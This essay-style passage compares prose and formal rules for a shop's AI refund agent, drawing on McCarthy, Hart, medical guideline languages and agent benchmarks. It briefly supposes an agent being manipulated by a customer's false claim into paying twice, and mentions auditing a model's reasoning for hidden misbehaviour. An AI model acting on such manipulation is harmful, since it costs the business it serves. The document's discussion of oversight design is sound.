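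Reviewers can also look for motives in the reasoning that some models write down before they act. Alamdari and colleagues note that this reasoning may reveal hidden misbehaviour, and that researchers are still measuring when it is reliable enough for oversight. When a model writes down less of its reasoning, an auditor has to rely more on the record of its tool calls. That record would still show a €140 refund with no approval request before it.

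The shop's gateway only has to detect a large refund with no approval, whatever the agent's motives. But it would do nothing about a harmful action that no rule describes.

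## What formal languages cannot say, and what that costs

A set of formal rules can miss a harmful action for three reasons. Sometimes the language can't express the necessary rule. Basic PDDL has no numbers, for example, so it can't express a limit of €100. Sometimes the language can express the rule, but only at great length, as when a rule needs forty exceptions. And sometimes nobody foresaw the situation. When the shop wrote its refund procedure, nobody imagined that a coffee machine might give a customer an electric shock.

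A richer language would let the shop state its limit, and a notation with default rules would shorten the list of exceptions. Neither would help with the electric shock, because the agent or a person has to recognise the problem when it comes up.

### McCarthy's rowing boat

McCarthy's *Circumscription* uses a rowing boat to explain the qualification problem, that nobody can write down every condition an action depends on. To row across a river, you need unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. Each new condition makes the rule harder to apply, and a reader can always think of another. The shop's *refund* action has the same problem. Its preconditions don't include that the customer's bank account is still open, or that her card company hasn't already returned the money.

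McCarthy imagined giving someone a puzzle about getting six people across a river in a small boat. The person suggests using a bridge half a mile upstream, because the puzzle doesn't rule one out. When McCarthy excludes bridges, the person proposes a helicopter. When McCarthy gives up and explains the solution, the person objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. Most people don't need these possibilities ruled out, because they assume nothing unusual is going on.

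Circumscription turns this assumption into a formal rule. The author writes that an action works unless something prevents it, and the program assumes that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. For a set of facts A and a property P, the rule is:

```
A(Φ) ∧ ∀x ( Φ(x) → P(x) )  →  ∀x ( P(x) → Φ(x) )
```

Here P means "is an obstacle to this refund", and Φ is a possible narrower reading of P. If Φ fits all the facts and covers only obstacles, then there are no obstacles beyond Φ. Suppose the shop's only relevant fact is that a missing approval is an obstacle. Taking Φ to mean "is the missing approval" satisfies both conditions, so the program concludes that there are no other obstacles. If the shop then adds that a closed bank account is also an obstacle, this Φ no longer fits the facts. The program withdraws its conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic a new fact never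 cancels an earlier conclusion.

One sentence can replace an endless list of conditions. But the conclusion is only a guess, and McCarthy noted that its correctness depends on taking all the relevant facts into account.

Instruction 6, "tell someone if something seems wrong", shows what this leaves out. McCarthy challenged his readers to express in their favourite formalism that, besides leaking, a boat has something else wrong with it. Logic can state the same about the coffee machine:

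```
∃x ( wrong(x, machine) ∧ x ≠ leak )
```

The obstacle is therefore the need to supply facts and rules in advance, rather than the language itself. A program will conclude that something is wrong only if this follows from what someone has supplied, and with circumscription it will otherwise assume that all is well. The shop wants its agent to notice signs that nobody listed, such as five customers in one week mentioning a phone call with Ana.

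### Vehicles in the park

"Be generous when a parcel was very late" has a different problem, which legal philosophers have discussed since the 1950s. In "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart considered a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Hart called this feature of general terms "open texture".

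Hart argued that better drafting can't remove it entirely, because lawmakers can't foresee every case and haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Until a child turns up with an electric toy car, for instance, nobody has had to choose between the child's pleasure and the quiet of the park. Someone who fixes the meaning of "vehicle" in advance makes that choice "in the dark", as Hart put it.

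The shop's owner is likewise sure that a coffee machine five weeks late was very late, but she has never thought about a birthday present that came two days after the party, or a snow shovel that arrived in April. A formal rule, such as a full refund only after a 14-day delay, would decide both cases before anyone had considered them, and would probably be wrong to deny a full refund for the present.

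The right meaning of a word can also depend on the rule's purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* (2002) describes a 1951 English case about a law that banned vehicles without air-filled tyres from the road. A man had put iron wheels on his chicken coop and towed it behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, but a higher court held that the coop was a vehicle because the law was meant to protect road surfaces. The same coop might not count as a vehicle under a tax on vehicles.

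People who build ontologies usually aim to define each term once and use it everywhere. Hart mocked lawyers for living in a "heaven of concepts" when they gave a word one meaning throughout the law, and his warning applies to ontologies too. If the shop defines `LateParcel` once, it may use the term both to compensate customers and to charge the courier. But a postal strike might excuse the courier, even though the customer still waited. The shop needs two terms, and someone has to notice that before it wrongly charges the courier.

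Still, ordinary language is less vague than these examples suggest. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued against Hart that even the clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. He asked whether the ban on vehicles would apply to a working army truck put on a pedestal as a war memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, replied that the example is striking only because a truck is a vehicle, and that nobody would ask whether the rule banned a memorial bed of poppies. By the same reasoning, "never refund an item twice" is clear in English in most cases, and a formal version adds little clarity to those.

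Schauer preferred another of Fuller's examples, in which a station bans sleeping and a passenger dozes off while waiting for a delayed train. He has plainly broken the rule, yet punishing him would be silly. The refund agent could face a similar case if its first payment went to a closed account and the bank sent it back. The gateway has a completed refund on record, so it blocks another one, and the customer gets nothing. The rule is already clear, so a more precise language would not help. A model given only the prose instruction might infer the rule's purpose and pay again. It might also pay again when a customer falsely claims that the first payment never arrived.

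### The six instructions in five kinds of language

The table shows how each kind of language handles the shop's instructions, and what someone has to decide in advance.

| Instruction | Ontology | PDDL | Task network | Workflow | Temporal rule | Decided in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify identity first | Defines the check but doesn't enforce the order | Precondition of *look up* | Order of steps in a method | Order of steps on each path | No *look up* before *verify* | What proves identity |
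| 2. Refund up to €100 alone | A class of small refunds | No approval needed unless `large` is true | Method `small-refund` | Branch on the price | No restriction on small refunds | The €100 limit |
| 3. Approval above €100 | Infers an approval even if the log has none | Precondition for each item | Method `large-refund` | Branch through the manager | No large refund before an approval | Whether a phone call counts |
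| 4. Never refund twice | At most one refund per item, but may treat two records as one | Precondition `not refunded` | One refund per request | One refund step per path | At most once per log | Whether a returned payment counts |
| 5. Be generous if very late | A class of very late parcels | A penalty for paying less | A separate method | A branch on days late, or a step for the model | A full refund if very late | Number of days and amount |
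| 6. Tell someone if something seems wrong | A class of problems that nobody has defined | An action for each listed sign | A last method that hands over the case | A handover at chosen points | If `wrong`, tell someone | The warning signs |

Every language except the ontology, which describes things rather than conduct, captures most of the first four instructions. The task network and the workflow prevent a second refund within one request, but they must check the order database to prevent one across requests.

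Instruction 5 becomes a number in every column, unless the workflow leaves the decision to the model. Instruction 2 was already a number, and formalizing it loses nothing. Hart observed that it doesn't matter which side of the road people drive on, as long as the rule is clear. A limit of €90 would have served the shop about as well as €100, and the owner wanted a fixed one. But she didn't want generosity to depend on whether a parcel took 13 days or 14.

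The handover in a task network looks the most useful for instruction 6, but it would not have caught the coffee machine request. The agent passes on any request that no method fits, and this one fitted the refund method. The suspicious part was the customer's story about Ana, which doesn't cause any method to fail.

### What happened to formal medical guidelines

Medicine has the longest experience of turning prose instructions into formal ones. Clinical guidelines advise doctors on tests and treatments, and since the 1990s researchers have developed languages that let computers process these guidelines. One such language, Asbru, describes care as a hierarchy of plans. *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance* explains that a plan can have conditions for starting, suspending, restarting, aborting and completing it.

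Asbru can also leave a choice open. A plan can have an intention, such as bringing a patient's diastolic blood pressure below 85. In an example from *Requirements for guidelines systems*, the guideline calls for an ACE inhibitor, a type of blood-pressure drug, to lower the pressure by at least 10 points, but the clinician chooses the drug and the dose. The shop could likewise require a refund of at least a fifth of the price for any very late parcel and let the model choose the exact amount. A program could check the minimum, although the shop would still have to define "very late".

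Ambiguity and gaps are common in written medical protocols, and a European project called Protocure tried to find them with formal methods. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the project planned to model two real protocols in Asbru, check them with an interactive theorem prover, and measure its success by the number of errors it found. Marcos, Berger and colleagues (2001) had already modelled an American protocol for jaundice in newborns and compared it with a paediatrician's decisions. A difference between the two may reveal a fault in the protocol, a mistake by the doctor, or a case that the protocol's writers hadn't considered.

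*Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of the field, reports that formal checks of clinical guidelines found contradictory recommendations, paths that led nowhere and overlapping medication schedules, which human reviewers had often missed. In one study it covers, the written guidelines explicitly addressed only 12.6% of theoretically possible patient profiles. That figure exaggerates the problem, since many of those profiles may never occur and guideline authors may leave others to the doctor on purpose. But the check lists the uncovered cases, so the authors can decide which gaps they intended.

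*Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* notes that encoding guidelines in PROforma, Arden Syntax or GLIF, three of the best-known languages, requires extensive manual work by specialists. Few hospitals adopted the encoded guidelines. *Improving the Quality and Utility of Electronic Health Record Data through Ontologies* found "very little practical use" of these three languages and a fourth, GDL. It attributes much of this to the lack of a standard way to connect a guideline's terms to the data in patient records. The number of guidelines may also have contributed. In November 2015, one American collection listed 486 for high blood pressure alone.

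Researchers later used Asbru to audit whether the care of people with type 2 diabetes complied with a guideline. For this, doctors could keep working from prose while a program compared their records with the formal version.

Researchers now use language models to encode guidelines, which should reduce the work. The terms must still be connected to the data, but this is much easier for the shop than for a hospital because the shop controls its order database and the *ask approval* tool. It can define `approved` by what the tool returns, but it has no data field for "something seems wrong".

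### The same procedure as prose, code and a flowchart

Formal instructions might also change how well an agent works. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this in *FlowBench* on 51 scenarios, such as booking travel and tracking parcels. They wrote each procedure in prose, had GPT-4 convert it into Python-style code and a text-based flowchart, and had people check that the content stayed the same.

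In one test, the model saw a correct conversation up to a certain point and had to choose the next tool call. Its choices were scored by F1, and a call counted as correct only if the tool and all required arguments were right. In the other test, the model handled a whole conversation with a simulated customer, and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether the model had met all the customer's goals.

| What GPT-4o received | F1 for the next tool call | Successful conversations |
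|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions only | 66.3 | 35.1% |
| Procedure in prose | 69.1 | 41.7% |
| Procedure in code | 69.0 | 43.2% |
| Procedure as a flowchart | 75.5 | 42.7% |

The flowchart was clearly better for choosing the next call, but its lead almost disappeared over whole conversations. Having a procedure at all mattered far more than its format. The weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did worse with code than with prose, succeeding in 31.3% of conversations compared with 37.0%. GPT-4 Turbo did best when it received all three versions together, succeeding in 45.3% of conversations compared with 41.5% for prose alone.

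These models are now at least two generations out of date. The experiment also couldn't measure what formalisation leaves out, because Xiao and colleagues allowed code comments for anything hard to express as code, and the flowchart boxes contained ordinary English. Such a flowchart combines a formal outline with prose instructions, so its good results don't show that the prose was unnecessary.

### Plans for web agents

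Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, compared plans in prose and in PDDL for 104 tasks on live websites. They measured the share of steps in a human-written plan that had an exact counterpart in the model's plan. With GPT-5 nano, a small model, that share was 60.6% for prose and 67.7% for PDDL. The PDDL plans were also shorter, averaging 4.4 steps instead of 5.5, and the agent needed about nine actions instead of twelve to carry them out.

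Some of the lost detail was useful, though. One task was to find the deals at a Six Flags amusement park. The prose plan included a fallback, which was to look for offers under tickets or prices if the site had no deals page. The PDDL plan had only three steps: open the deals section, select the park and extract the deals. The agent failed to select the park and never found the deals.

The measure favours plans without fallbacks because it counts any step beyond those in the human plans as unmatched, and the human plans had only about three steps each. One published example of an unmatched step is an instruction to search again if the first search finds nothing.

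Revising the plan once after a failed attempt substantially improved the model's success rate in both formats. But the share of human steps missing from the PDDL plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%, while for prose it stayed at about 4%. The model may have lost track of part of the task, or some of the missing steps may have been ones it had already completed, since its instructions told it to list only the remaining steps if it continued an old plan.

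The experiment provides little evidence about formal checking. The model wrote its PDDL plan first and then wrote the actions' preconditions, which it was told to make fit the plan, so they couldn't reveal a bad plan. Better plans also had a limited effect, because the agent succeeded in only 36.4% of tasks even with the human plans. It often repeated actions that had no effect or opened links that didn't exist.

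### Formatted answers and reasoning

A related dispute concerns the format of a model's answers rather than its instructions. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a format such as JSON, and that stricter formats did more damage. But a strict format helped on some classification tasks. One cause of the damage, seen in a test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, was that the model put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it gave its answer before working it out.

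The company .txt, which makes software for formatted output, objected in *Say What You Mean* (2024) that the study had used poorer prompts for the formatted answers. It reran three of the tests on a small Llama model with better-matched prompts, and the formatted answers scored slightly higher. The company has a commercial interest in that result, but its criticism of the prompts is fair.

Both sides tested models from 2024. Current models usually reason before they answer, so a format that applies only to the answer should do less harm. Small models also gave better results in IBM's PDL after its developers separated the thought from the tool request. The shop can likewise let its agent reason freely about a complaint and require a fixed format only for the call to *refund*.

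### Why AI companies write their own rules in prose

The companies that train language models also describe good behaviour mostly in prose. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how its Claude models should think and act. In it, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, because rules often fail in situations their authors didn't anticipate. It also worries that training a model to follow a rule even where the rule serves no purpose could teach the model the wrong lesson about itself, for instance that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people.

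OpenAI's *Model Spec* is also written in prose. OpenAI ranks instructions by who gave them, wants its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and illustrates many principles with sample conversations. Both companies keep some fixed limits. Anthropic, for example, forbids Claude to help anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties, whatever the argument.

Judgement is hard to audit. If the agent refunds €60 to one customer and €90 to another for similar delays, an auditor can't tell from the instruction "be generous" whether it made a mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate, and it recommends them where errors would be severe.

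The shop can partly audit the agent's judgement by testing it for consistency. It could give the agent the same complaint twenty times, changing only the customer's name or the politeness of the message, and compare the refunds. A wide spread would reveal a problem even if nobody could name the right amount. The test would not detect an agent that consistently refunded too little.

The companies' argument also applies less to the shop than to a general assistant. Anthropic has to prepare Claude for almost any request, while the refund agent has five tools and one procedure. Most of the harm the agent could do would come from using *refund*, *look up* or *message*, and the shop already knows several things it never wants the agent to do with them.

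### Controlled English

One compromise is to write instructions in controlled English, which keeps ordinary words but restricts the grammar. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering*, designed a version for prompts called CNL-P. It has marked sections for the agent's role, its constraints, its data and the steps of the task. Part of the shop's prompt might look like this:

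```
[DEFINE_CONSTRAINTS:]
  Approval: If <REF>amount</REF> is over €100, get a manager's approval first.
  Lateness: Be generous when a parcel was very late.
[END_CONSTRAINTS]
```

A checking program can confirm that `amount` refers to a variable the author has defined, and that its type fits wherever the prompt uses it. Xing and colleagues tested their program on 47 prompts with planted errors. It found every error, while GPT-4o got 76.6% right. GPT-4o repeatedly missed a region code, JP, that wasn't among the five a tool accepted. The program's perfect score isn't surprising, because the planted errors were the kinds that a program like theirs looks for.

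CNL-P doesn't seem to confuse models. Five models from 2024 did about as well with it as with ordinary prose on six classification tasks, even though they were given no explanation of the notation. But the two raters with no technical background found CNL-P less readable than two simpler prompt templates, because they had trouble with the types and variables. The shop's managers might too.

Xing and colleagues rate their language, CNL-P, on Tobias Kuhn's scale, which scores controlled languages from 1 to 5 for precision, expressiveness, naturalness and simplicity. They give it a 3 for precision and a 5 for expressiveness, which means it can convey anything one person could tell another. CNL-P is this expressive because prompt authors can write free English inside its sections, but the checking program doesn't interpret that English. It would accept both constraints above, and it would still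 accept the first if 100 were changed to 1,000. Controlled English can catch mistakes in the parts that connect a prompt to its tools, but not mistakes in what the rules mean.

### Formal rules for what the shop can't undo

A more promising compromise is to use formal rules for a few serious actions and prose for everything else. Hart's comparison of two kinds of law suggests how to divide them. The law can forbid killing with a fixed rule because very little outweighs a life, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to describe. For everyday safety, it requires only "due care", because the right precautions vary too much from case to case. Courts work out what due care means as cases arise.

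By that test, instructions 1, 3 and 4 should be formal rules. The shop hardly ever has a good reason to show an order to a stranger, pay a large refund without approval or pay twice. Instruction 1 probably needs a formal rule most, because the shop may be able to recover a mistaken payment but can't undo showing a customer's address to a stranger. Instructions 5 and 6 should stay in prose, and managers can add examples from the cases they review, much as courts do.

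Instruction 2 lets the agent use its judgement on refunds up to €100, so no single mistake can cost more than that. But over a month with ten thousand refunds, an agent that was far too generous could lose the shop up to €1 million without breaking any of the formal rules. The shop should therefore also set a formal limit on the total refunded each day, which would stop the payments long before a bookkeeper noticed.

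The formal rules also need a way to handle exceptions like the sleeping passenger. If the bank returns a payment and the gateway blocks a second one, the agent should be able to pass the case to a manager who can authorise an exception, and the log should record who authorised it and why. If managers keep authorising the same exception, the shop should rewrite the rule.
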